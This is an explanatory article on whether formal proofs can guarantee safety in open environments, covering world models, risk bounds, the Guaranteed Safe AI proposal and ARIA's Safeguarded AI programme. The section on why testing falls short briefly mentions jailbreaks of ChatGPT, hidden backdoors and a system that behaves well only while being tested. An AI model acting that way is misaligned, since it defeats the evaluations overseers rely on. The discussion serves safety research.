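# Can safety be formally guaranteed in open environments?

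## What a formal safety guarantee states, and what makes an environment open

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification within a stated model of its environment, or a proven bound on the probability that it does not. The specification states precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, for instance that a car never touches the obstacle in front of it. The model, which researchers often call a world model, describes mathematically how the environment behaves and how it responds to the system's actions. Computer scientists have worked on such proofs since the 1960s, at first for sorting programs and later for a C compiler and an operating system kernel. A public road or the internet is a harder setting because nobody can list in advance everything that may happen there. Researchers disagree about whether a proof can still guarantee that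 a whole system is safe in such a setting, and most of the dispute is about the model of the environment.

### The conditional form

In classical verification, as *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) describes it, a designer supplies a model of the system, a model M of the environment in which it will run, and a specification S. An algorithm then decides whether every execution of the system in that environment satisfies S. A positive answer is a conditional guarantee that the system satisfies S if the environment behaves in one of the ways M includes.

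The logic that engineers use for cars and robots makes the condition explicit. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a verification of a driving model for self-driving cars, proves statements of the form A → [α]P, which means that from any starting state that satisfies A, every state the modelled car α can reach satisfies P. The proof therefore guarantees P on the road only if the car starts in a state that satisfies A and its real motion is one that α contains.

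*Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) includes a toy case that shows how much a guarantee can depend on its assumptions. A robot searches a grid for a human. Checking the robot's reasoning alone establishes that it either comes to believe it sees the human or visits every square. Proving that it finds the human also requires assuming that the robot believes it sees a human exactly when the two share a square, that its belief about its own position is accurate, and that the human does not move. If the human walks away, the proof is still valid but no longer applies.

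*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) distinguishes an abstract guarantee, which is a property proven of a model, from an operational guarantee, which is the matching claim about the real machine in its surroundings. The abstract guarantee implies the operational one only when combined with assumptions that tie the model to the world. The paper extracts 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance from 2014 to 2024. Of the labels attached to these assumptions, 53.8% concerned modelling and only 7.1% concerned the environment and the other agents in it. The low figure suggests, if anything, that guarantees' dependence on the environment often goes unstated. It does not show that the dependence is small, because the count covers only what researchers write down, and some modelling assumptions may include premises about the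 world.

### Sound models

A model is sound if it contains every behaviour that the real environment can show. A proof that covers every behaviour in a sound model therefore also covers every real behaviour. If the real environment behaves in a way that is not in the model, the system may still remain safe, but the proof does not cover that case.

Control engineers call this relation conformance. A model conforms to a real system if, at every time step, the set of outputs the model can reach contains the set the real system can reach. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes this condition as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because if the real system can produce an output that the model leaves out, then "the system never produces this output" holds for the model but not for the real system.

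A model in which anything can happen is sound, but no useful property holds in it. A useful model must be wide enough to cover reality and narrow enough to prove something. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, build such a model by adding bounded uncertainty to a simple one and shrinking that uncertainty as far as the measurements allow. They state that finite data cannot certify exact conformance, so the guarantee is a probability. For a pendulum, 500 measured swings are enough to show, with confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁶, that a new swing stays inside the model with probability at least 0.95. Raising that probability to 0.98 takes about 1,160 swings. Both figures assume that the measured and future swings are independent draws from one distribution, so they do not cover a new kind of disturbance, such as somebody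 knocking the table next year.

Other premises cannot be proved at all. *Igloo* (2020), a method for verifying distributed computer systems, assumes that the modelled environment includes all possible behaviours of the real one. A verified operating system could justify part of that assumption, but the assumptions about what an attacker can do would remain, and no formal proof eliminates them. *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts* (Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) argues that designers cannot show that assumptions about an environment hold until that environment is fixed. It proposes a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the assumptions behind a guarantee still hold. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) also adds monitors to its proofs, because any model deviates from the real system to some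 extent.

### A car on ice

Take a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and let the model contain a reaction time of 1 s and a braking deceleration of at least 6 m/s². The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 + \frac{400}{12} \approx 53 \text{ m}.$$

An engineer can therefore prove that a car whose controller always keeps 54 m of clear road ahead never hits a stationary obstacle. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver only 1 m/s², the car still covers 20 m before the brakes act, but the braking distance grows to 400/2 = 200 m, for a total of 220 m. With only 54 m available, the car hits the obstacle at about 18 m/s, having lost less than a tenth of its speed.

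Every line of the proof is still valid. Its premise, a deceleration of at least 6 m/s², is false on this road.

The engineer can fix the model by lowering the assumed deceleration to 1 m/s², so that it covers both surfaces. The car must then keep a 220 m gap at 20 m/s, or slow to about 9 m/s to keep the 54 m gap, whichever surface it is on.

### The two-term bound

How much safety does a proof buy if its model may fail? Let H be the event that harm occurs, meaning a breach of the specification, and let M be the event that the environment stays within the model. Harm happens either while the model holds or while it does not, so

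$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } M) + P(H \text{ and not } M).$$

Harm outside the model cannot be more probable than leaving the model in the first place. Hence

$$P(H) \le P(H \text{ and } M) + P(\text{not } M).$$

The probability of harm is at most the probability of harm while the model holds (the in-model term) plus the probability that the model fails (the model-failure term). A proof reduces only the in-model term. Suppose the model assumes there is no ice, but one journey in a thousand meets it. The bound is then about one in a thousand, whether the proof has reduced the in-model term to one in a billion or to zero. At that point, a thermometer to warn of possible ice would improve safety more than further work on the proof.

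*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) makes the same division for scientific estimates of catastrophic risk. It gives the example of a report that estimates the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening in that case, the overall probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure. The same applies to an argument that the catastrophe is impossible, since that argument may also be flawed.

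Their example also shows how loose the two-term bound can be. The bound counts every failure of the model as harmful, which would turn their one in a million into one in a thousand. But a car that meets ice on an empty road comes to no harm. Someone who knows how often failures are harmless can calculate a tighter bound, though often nobody knows. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that doubt about an argument could just as well lower the risk. They answer that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They concede that no further argument removes the remainder completely, though an independent one makes it smaller.

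A flaw in the proof, or in the software that checks it, counts as a failure of the model for this purpose. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, takes up Bev Littlewood's related idea that a piece of software can be given a probability of being imperfect. That probability connects correctness, which a proof addresses, to reliability, which is what matters for the whole system.

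Neither term covers a harm that the specification omits. Suppose the car brakes on a dry road and stops in 53 m, as the proof requires, and a lorry behind runs into it. The model held and the car never touched the obstacle ahead, so the specification was met. egdaylight, a blogger on the history of computing, quotes the software safety specialist Nancy Leveson as writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". That is a strong claim and the quotation comes without figures, but whatever the proportion is, a system can meet its specification and still be involved in an accident.

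### Open environments and kinds of uncertainty

An open environment is one where the possible events cannot all be listed in advance. Chess is closed because its rules fix every legal move. A road is open because a model of it can include rain, ice and pedestrians but will still leave something out, such as a mattress falling off a van. *Pareto-Rational Verification* states that in some settings it may be impossible to provide a faithful and sufficiently precise model of the environment.

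An out-of-distribution (OOD) event is one unlike those in the data or model used to build or check a system. Whether an event is OOD therefore depends on the system's history, so ice is OOD for a car tested only in summer but ordinary for one tested through a northern winter. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) shows how test data limits a guarantee. The researchers recorded eight braking tests on a test bench for car brakes, using a single disc and pad under conditions that included cold, hot, wet and corroded surfaces. Their statistical guarantee covers only future cases exchangeable with the recorded ones, which means, roughly, that shuffling old and new cases together would not change the probabilities. They say that a practically useful guarantee would need far more tests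 under more varied conditions.

Uncertainty comes in several kinds, and they call for different remedies. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness in the process itself that more data does not remove, from epistemic uncertainty, which is lack of knowledge that more data or a better model could reduce. For a predicted quantity y, such as the stopping distance, and an unknown condition θ, such as the road surface, the variance splits into two parts:

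$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{E_\theta[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid \theta)]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta(E[y \mid \theta])}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Suppose a driver thinks dry tarmac and ice are equally likely, with mean stopping distances of 53 m and 220 m, and stops on either surface have a standard deviation of 3 m. The aleatoric part of the variance in stopping distance, which comes from the scatter between stops, is 9 m². The epistemic part, which comes from not knowing the surface, is about 7,000 m², and tapping the brakes once would remove nearly all of it. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic depends partly on the model, as Haußmann and colleagues point out. A die roll counts as random only because the usual model leaves out the motion of the hand.

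In the example, the driver could at least estimate the probability of ice. Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty for which no single probability can be justified. A common way to represent it is with a set of probability distributions. If a manufacturer can justify only the claim that between one journey in a thousand and one in ten meets ice, the model-failure term is a range, and anyone interpreting the bound cautiously has to use one in ten.

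Road friction is a known unknown. Engineers do not know its value on a given morning, but they know it exists and can measure it, give it a range or assume the worst. An unknown unknown is a type of event that nobody listed, so the model has no variable for it. *The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) opens with an example. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland indicated a large contingent of Soviet missiles because the rising moon was reflecting its radar signals. Even a familiar event can be an unknown unknown for a system if none of its designers thought to put it in the model.

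More data of the same kind does not fix this. A learner is misspecified when none of the hypotheses it considers is true, and Haußmann and colleagues note that the resulting error persists even with infinite data, until someone enlarges the set of hypotheses or revises the assumptions behind it. An engineer can move a known unknown into the in-model term by widening the model to include it, but unknown unknowns stay in the model-failure term. That term is itself partly subject to Knightian uncertainty, because there are no records of how often unlisted types of event occur. Researchers also disagree about how well a system can measure its own ignorance.

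### A proven part and a safe whole

Most existing proofs cover a single component, such as a controller, a protocol or a braking rule. Whole-system safety also depends on the other components and the surroundings, which for a car include the tyres, the cameras, the person in the driver's seat and the traffic. Smith thought there was little value in showing that one part of a flawed system was good.

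Lützow and colleagues prove that if each subsystem has a conformant model, the combined model conforms to the combined system, whether the subsystems run in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. On their test bench, they combined a model of the hydraulic unit with a model of the friction between pad and disc. However, the theorem needs a conformant model of every subsystem, and a guarantee for the whole system would also need one for the road and everyone on it, which nobody can put on a test bench.

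Supporters of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal accept that a guarantee is conditional, and want AI systems to come with proofs relative to an explicit world model that people can inspect and improve. Their critics hold that in an open world most of the risk comes from the model being wrong, and that no proof will cover that risk. Others would have a system consider many candidate models and refuse any action if the upper bound on its probability of harm, given uncertainty about which model is right, is too high. Safety engineers mostly rely on a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, writes that testing, analysis and monitoring build confidence in the safety case over the whole life of the system.

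## The case for guarantees relative to an explicit world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for proofs relative to an explicit world model. Builders of aircraft and nuclear power plants already have to show that what they build meets a high standard of safety. The paper's seventeen authors, who include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want the same requirement for developers of powerful AI systems. They argue that testing cannot satisfy it once a system meets conditions its testers never saw.

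Reasoning from a model can cover conditions that were never tested. If friction is a variable in the model, the braking formula gives a stopping distance of 220 m on ice without a test there.

### Why supporters do not settle for testing

Dalrymple and colleagues note that testers examined ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor that is cryptographically hard to find without knowing the trigger, and a system that recognised it was being tested could behave well only during the test.

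Their example of honest testing is a self-driving car that drives a million miles without its test driver intervening. They accept that the car then probably fails less than once in a million miles, as long as it stays in the same operating domain. The inference no longer holds if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. Even without that change, the evidence is fairly weak, because a car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance of passing the test.

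Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, puts the contrast in symbols. An evaluation poses a finite set of questions to an AI system and estimates how often the answers are unsafe. He would prefer a bound of the form

$$\text{for every } C \in I:\quad P(\text{unsafe trajectory} \mid C) \le p,$$

where I is an infinite family of plausible initial conditions in the place where the system will run. No test can go through an infinite family one by one, but a proof can cover all of it at once. The word "plausible" matters a good deal here, because somebody still has to decide what goes into I.

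The proposal builds on two earlier works. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) make the boldest claim, that building systems that provably satisfy human requirements is the only path that guarantees safe, controlled artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI with broadly human-level ability or better). They hold that people can model physical, digital and even social systems precisely, and can demand a safety proof for each action an AI system recommends, even if nobody understands how the system works.

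The other forerunner is *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022) by Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, which sets out fifteen principles for proving things about systems that contain learned components. One principle, as Dalrymple and colleagues report it, is to state safety for the whole system. For example, nobody knows how to formally define correct recognition of a pedestrian in a camera image, but an engineer can define what counts as the car hitting one. Seshia and his co-authors also propose ways to split a proof about the whole system into obligations on parts that have no specifications of their own.

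Dalrymple and colleagues claim less than Tegmark and Omohundro do, although both are among the paper's seventeen authors. They allow that other routes to a quantitative guarantee may exist, and want testing to continue alongside their own approach. They also doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both readable and highly accurate.

### The definition

A Guaranteed Safe AI system, as Dalrymple and colleagues define it, comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. They set three criteria:

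- The specification encodes the risks that society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
- The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, or an estimate that converges on the right answer as computation increases.
- The world model should include all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of including too much.

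An appendix gives a formal version. The world model is a function

$$m : S \times A \to \mathcal{P}(\Delta(O \times S)).$$

Given a state from S and an action from A, the world model m returns a set of probability distributions over the system's next observation (from O) and the next state. If the set has one member, m is an ordinary probabilistic model. A larger set expresses Knightian uncertainty. A policy π is the rule the AI system uses to choose actions. The specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, which the verifier computes or estimates. The system qualifies if the result falls within a permissible range.

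The car from the braking example fits this scheme. Suppose that every journey includes one sudden obstacle, and that we can justify saying only that ice affects between one journey in a thousand and one in ten. The model m then returns a set of distributions that covers this range. Let ψ be the lowest probability in the set that the car stops in time. Driving at 20 m/s with a 54 m gap scores 0.9, because the car hits the obstacle whenever there is ice. If society requires at least 0.999, this policy fails. Driving at 9 m/s with the same gap scores 1, because the car stops in time with or without ice.

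The formal version doesn't require m to match the real world, so a car with a flawless proof in a model without ice satisfies it. Only the third informal criterion rules that car out. That criterion in effect requires a sound model, but it is worded as a "should".

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0, which gives no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, and considers only the top three levels strong enough. A level 8 verifier can report how much of the space of possibilities it has covered so far. Level 9 gives a true upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. For outright proofs, the paper considers level 9 sufficient, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. An untrusted AI system can therefore search for the proof, and people need to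 trust only the checker. This part of the proposal seems solid, and it depends very little on how open the environment is.

### World models, from none to all possible worlds

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of modelling the world by how much safety each would give if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed.

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation |
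| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models written by humans |
| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

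A chatbot that its developer releases after a round of tests is at level 0. A simple example at level 5, the top of the scale, is a sorting program, which returns a sorted list whatever the state of the world. It can reach that level because the requirement concerns only its output. Dalrymple notes that requirements on inputs and outputs alone can express some useful properties but no physical kind of safety. "The car hits nobody" is false in some possible world for any car that moves, so the most important safety claims about driving cannot reach level 5.

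Dalrymple and colleagues place engineers' hand-written models, such as those for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars, at level 4 or 5. This looks too high by their own descriptions of the levels. A hand-written traffic model is not quantified over all possible worlds or derived from physics, so level 3 seems more accurate. They add that engineers have managed to build such models where the surroundings were known or controllable.

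For Level 4, the ambitious option, the authors think that current theories of physics are accurate enough, and they would have the specification require the system to stay within the conditions where those theories hold. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher quoted in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), doubts that such a proof would stay relevant when physics is next revised. The more practical obstacles, which the authors raise themselves, are that the computation would be immense and that physics alone does not determine whether a molecule is toxic. Toxicity depends on the state of human cells, which somebody has to infer from data.

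They expect that machines will have to do much of the modelling for the economy, an ecosystem or a crowd of people, but warn that many machine-learning methods are "prone to being confidently incorrect in novel situations". Language models could write the world model as a readable probabilistic program. Alternatively, a learning system could infer a distribution over theories from data, an approach that Bengio has developed into a separate proposal. Keeping this distribution is meant to remedy overconfidence, since the system has a reason for doubt where the theories it still considers possible disagree.

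### Specifications, from none to everything people want

The scale for specifications has eight levels.

| Level | Safety specification |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | A pool of human judges who go by intuition |
| 2 | A text in ordinary language that a black-box AI system interprets |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | A logical formula in which neural networks stand for some human concepts |
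| 5 | A composition of parts that AI systems write and humans audit |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties, at great effort |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts |

A text generator released with no stated limits on its output is at level 0, so nothing it does could count as a breach. At level 7, a household robot's specification would define what the residents of any home would want in any situation, and nobody has such a specification. The near-term candidates among the paper's examples are around level 3, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot produce certain pathogens, or a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials.

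A more ambitious specification also needs a richer world model. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier would need a model of what happens to people who follow the advice. Dalrymple's thesis contains a sample specification that shows how such a requirement might look:

$$P(\text{someone is harmed under the AI who would not be if the AI did nothing}) < 10^{-4}.$$

Comparing an AI system's actions with doing nothing keeps it from being blamed for harms that would have happened anyway, but the comparison also misses some real failures. If the controller of an insulin pump withholds a dose, the patient comes to the same harm as if the controller had done nothing, so the formula does not count it. Dalrymple and colleagues give a definition in an appendix that would catch this case. Under that definition, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than a context-dependent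 default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. With a normal dose as the default, the missed dose is a harm. However, somebody has to supply the defaults for every context, and they say that applying the definition in a complex model is "to put it mildly, a challenge".

Using a convenient proxy for harm is also dangerous because a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary circumstances can stop doing so when a capable system optimises against it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Proponents of this approach reply that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the system should do, which seems right.

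### How the proposal deals with openness

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues tell the reader to assume that distribution shift will occur, meaning that a system will face conditions that differ from those it was built and tested on. They consider this especially important because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

The scheme addresses uncertainty about the world model in several ways. The verifier can work with a distribution over world models, or a set of them, so that the guarantee reflects doubt about which is right. For people, the recommended approach is nondeterminism. The modeller lists a set of possible behaviours without predicting which will occur or assigning them probabilities, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set. This keeps the model readable without any claim to understand human psychology.

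The method has a price in performance. Suppose that a pedestrian stands at the kerb 10 m ahead and the model says only that he may step into the lane at any moment and stop there. With a reaction time of 1 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car can stop within 10 m only if

$$v + \frac{v^2}{12} \le 10,$$

which gives a speed of about 6.5 m/s, or 23 km/h. On a street where somebody is always standing 10 m ahead, the car never goes faster than that, although hardly any of these people will step out. In return, the engineer needs no theory of why pedestrians step out. The guarantee still covers only the behaviours on the list, and a passer-by who drops a pane of glass in front of the tyres is probably not on it.

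The paper's sketch of a self-driving car combines these tools. The car would satisfy a full specification in a stated set of traffic scenarios and a smaller core specification outside them. When it leaves those scenarios, runtime monitors would hand control to a backup system whose model assumes less about the surroundings. A single system can also use strict models for some parts, such as its sensors, and looser ones for others, such as social life.

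### What a fallible model leaves of the guarantee

A proof in a model that may be wrong is still worth something, and Dalrymple and colleagues put a figure on it for what they call a very simple case. The system runs for n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. If the system provably satisfies the specification in the model, then one should believe that it does so in the real world with probability at least

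$$(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

The world model holds at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε. At each later step, if it has held so far, it holds again with probability at least 1 − ε. The proof applies for as long as the model holds.

Even a small ε eats up the guarantee over a long run. With ε = 0.0001 and n = 10,000,

$$0.9999^{10\,000} \approx 0.37,$$

so a model that is right 99.99% of the time at each step supports only a 37% guarantee. To reach 99% over the same run, ε must be about 0.01/10,000, or one in a million. And 10,000 steps is a short run, since a controller that makes ten decisions a second gets through them in under 17 minutes. A car on the road for 300 hours a year takes nearly 11 million steps, and a 99% guarantee for the year requires an ε of about one in a billion.

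The missing 63% in the first example is an upper limit on the model-failure term, so these figures are lower bounds on safety.

The formula also requires ε to bound the risk of failure at each step given that the model has held at every earlier one. If ε is only the overall frequency of failure at each step, the guaranteed probability for a journey of ten thousand steps with an ε of 0.0001 is zero, because the failures could all fall on different journeys and so affect every journey. With the same ε, a single cause such as a frozen road could instead make the model wrong at every step of a journey or at none. The model would then hold throughout 99.99% of journeys.

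Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period and verifying it again before the next. This makes each proof easier, and the guarantee in the example is 99% for a period of 100 steps. Over a hundred such periods, though, it falls back to 37% unless somebody uses the observations from one period to detect when the model has started to fail.

The footnote gives no method for finding ε, but one could estimate it from data. Showing with 95% confidence that ε is at most one in a billion takes about three billion steps without a failure of the model. At ten steps a second, that is some 83,000 hours of driving, which a hundred cars on the road day and night could record in five weeks. An engineer can also check a traffic model against recordings of human drivers, with no AI system at the wheel, and count model failures that did no damage, which is a real advantage over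 waiting for accidents. But the calculation treats every step as an independent draw from the same conditions that the car will meet later. Consecutive tenths of a second on one motorway are far from independent, and the paper's own advice is to assume that conditions will change. An ε measured last year therefore bounds next year's risk only under the kind of assumption for which the paper criticises testing.

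Physics can justify a very small ε for a sensor or a brake, but not for the people in the road. A learner that assigns probabilities to many theories can compute its own ε, but that ε is reliable only if one of the theories is close to the truth. Otherwise ε comes from expert judgement, which may give only a range. If the upper end of that range is one in ten thousand, the guarantee for a 17-minute drive is 37%.

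### The reply that every method rests on assumptions

Dalrymple and colleagues expect the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and they give three answers. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens where the model is unreliable. This works to the extent that ε, or its equivalent, is correct.

The paper also argues that the worst scenarios involve an AI system that carries out complicated plans with high reliability, and that if such a system can exist, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible too. This inference is weaker than it looks because an attacker needs to know much less about the world than a guarantor, who must, for example, rule out every route into a network rather than find one that works. A human auditor also couldn't use an accurate model buried in the weights of a dangerous AI system,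 and the paper concedes that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and readability where people are involved.

The case rests on the third answer, that any strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and a world model "simply makes these assumptions explicit". Testing, for example, relies on the belief that future conditions will resemble those of the tests. Explicit assumptions are also easier to question. A regulator who reads that a car's proof assumes a deceleration of at least 6 m/s² can ask whether that holds in winter, but nobody can do the same for an assumption hidden in ten million training images. The paper also argues that rival companies or states could check one another's proofs against a published specification without much mutual trust, and that much of the cost of building specifications and verification tools is incurred only once.

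Testing and formal proof both rest on assumptions, but the assumptions may differ. A test drive on a real road exposes the car to whatever happens there, including things nobody thought to write down, such as a mattress falling off a van. An explicit model includes an event only if a person, or a machine learning from data, has added it. Every proof therefore has an extra premise, that nothing outside the model matters, and writing out the other premises does not make this one any easier to check.

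Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that if nobody can make a world model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure it by any other means. A sceptic can accept this and reply that "ensure" is too high a standard for a public road, so effort should go elsewhere. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a portfolio of methods, in which testing gives weak assurance early and guarantees give stronger assurance where they are possible.

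### The ARIA programme and its change of course

The largest attempt to build all this has been Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, launched it as programme director and described the plan in his 2024 thesis. Advanced AI systems would help experts write an auditable world model and a specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. The resulting "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within limits the proof covers.

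The plan had three strands, for tools, machine learning and applications. By the end, Dalrymple wanted a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid or planning clinical trials. The criteria for early applications avoided the hardest kinds of openness. Suitable problems had to be "known in principle", with a solid scientific understanding and adequate measurements, and "predictable in principle", so that small errors in the starting conditions would not make the forecast useless. He hoped that success would persuade companies and states to use the most powerful AI only inside systems with such guarantees. He thought this would happen only if the method was ready within 15 years and preserved more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

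The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams were working on applications in April 2025. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning strand, but called off the selection in November 2025. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Each leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought that commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the strand was meant to develop. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have won the money. ARIA said its "conviction in the vision" of the programme was unchanged.

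ARIA then cancelled the applications strand's planned second call, according to its *Safeguarded AI* web page. The call was for cyber-physical applications, which join software to physical machinery. Existing projects will run to their scheduled end. ARIA's reason is that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". It seems to think that a gatekeeper protects the public only if people cannot use the same AI without it. Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped to run the programme from the start, took over as director.

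In May 2026 Ammann gave two reasons for the new course in *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis. AI had advanced faster than the first thesis foresaw, so ARIA moved the £18 million into a larger effort on open-source tools for modelling and proof. A timely international consensus on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. The programme, which ends in late 2027, focuses first on cybersecurity. Energy, transport and medical devices remain planned for later, as the tools mature.

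Neither Ammann nor ARIA reports finding that guarantees in an open world are impossible. Their stated reasons concern the speed of AI progress, public access to dangerous models, and politics. But ARIA has also dropped the planned call that would have extended the method further into physical environments, so the programme is now less likely to show that such guarantees are possible.

Cybersecurity, the new focus, suits proof much better than driving does. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for proposals, defines "pure cyber" as attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. It says the attack surface for these attacks is bounded and can in principle be fully characterised. If engineers can specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, attackers have no vulnerabilities left to find. Until recently, this took too much work to be practical. Verifying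 seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly one line per person per day. AI systems may greatly reduce that work. ARIA cites a benchmark on which language models, given only a formal specification, produced verified programs for 82% of the tasks in one verification language and 27% in another.

Even so, the definition of pure cyber excludes deception of staff, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical side channels. ARIA quotes estimates that pure cyber accounts for only 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. It acknowledges that a specification may be incomplete, a threat model may omit real paths of attack, and trusted components may rest on assumptions that fail in use. It therefore planned to pay a separate team to attack each verified system in every eight-week cycle.

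Since the call, ARIA has chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The call continues on a rolling basis, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* notice gives 31 October 2026 as a cut-off for further proposals, at £2.5–3.5 million per team. The theory part of the programme continues to work on wider world models. ARIA's *Funded projects* page still lists soundly over-approximating a wide range of application domains as a goal, and shows an Oxford project on formally certifying AI agents "in the world" as active.

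## The case that no proof can cover the open world

Sceptics give two reasons for thinking that no proof can guarantee that a system is safe in an open environment. One is that nobody knows enough about biology, people or society to write the model that such a proof needs. The other is that a family of mathematical theorems limits what any algorithm can establish about programs. The first is the stronger objection, although the second sounds more final.

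### Moving the problem into the model

In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing tool Hypothesis, objects that with a proof relative to a world model, "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", because someone would still have to convince him that the model matches the world closely enough. He likes formal verification as one method among several, but he would rather see researchers spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking directly why it would or wouldn't happen.

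Moving a problem can still be progress, though. An engineer who reduces "the car never hits the obstacle" to "the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s²" can test the second claim on a track. The objection holds when the new problem is as hard as the old one.

Mars landings show how much can lie outside a proof. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the software that landed the Perseverance rover in 2021, but their proofs did not cover the physical descent. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, flawless software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

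To cover the rest, an engineer would need a model of the physical world, and sceptics doubt that physics, chemistry and biology can supply a complete set of formal rules. Supporters answer that physics already has them, citing the physicist Sean Carroll, who argues that the known particles and forces account for everything in everyday life. That may well be right, but hardly anyone can use those laws directly. Computing an oxygen nucleus from the equations for its quarks appears to be far beyond today's supercomputers. Engineers instead use layers of approximations for molecules, fluids and steel, and take many of the constants from measurements. A strict proof from the laws of physics would need a proven limit on the error of every layer.

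Even with perfect rules, predicting what a system will do requires knowing the state it starts in. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a map of the whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes, and it would still show the brain at only one moment.

Supporters have a good reply here, which is that a guarantee does not require an exact prediction. Take a weight on a spring of stiffness k, swinging without friction. Its total energy E stays constant, and the energy stored in the spring, kx²/2, can never exceed it. The distance x from the resting point therefore satisfies

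$$|x| \le \sqrt{\frac{2E}{k}}.$$

A weight on a spring with k = 200 N/m and at most 1 J of energy never moves more than 10 cm from rest. To establish this bound, the engineer needs only an upper limit on the energy, not a starting position or a simulation. But the bound assumes that nobody pushes the weight. If someone bumps it and adds 3 J, it can move 20 cm from rest. Rough measurements are often good enough for a guarantee, but the list of influences has to be complete.

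Supporters cite bridges as evidence that such lists can be good enough in practice. Engineers design bridges from equations, material tables and rules, and collapses are rare. Sceptics answer that the rules work because the designer wants the bridge to stand. A designer who wanted it to fall could probably obey every rule and exploit some load or joint that the rules don't cover.

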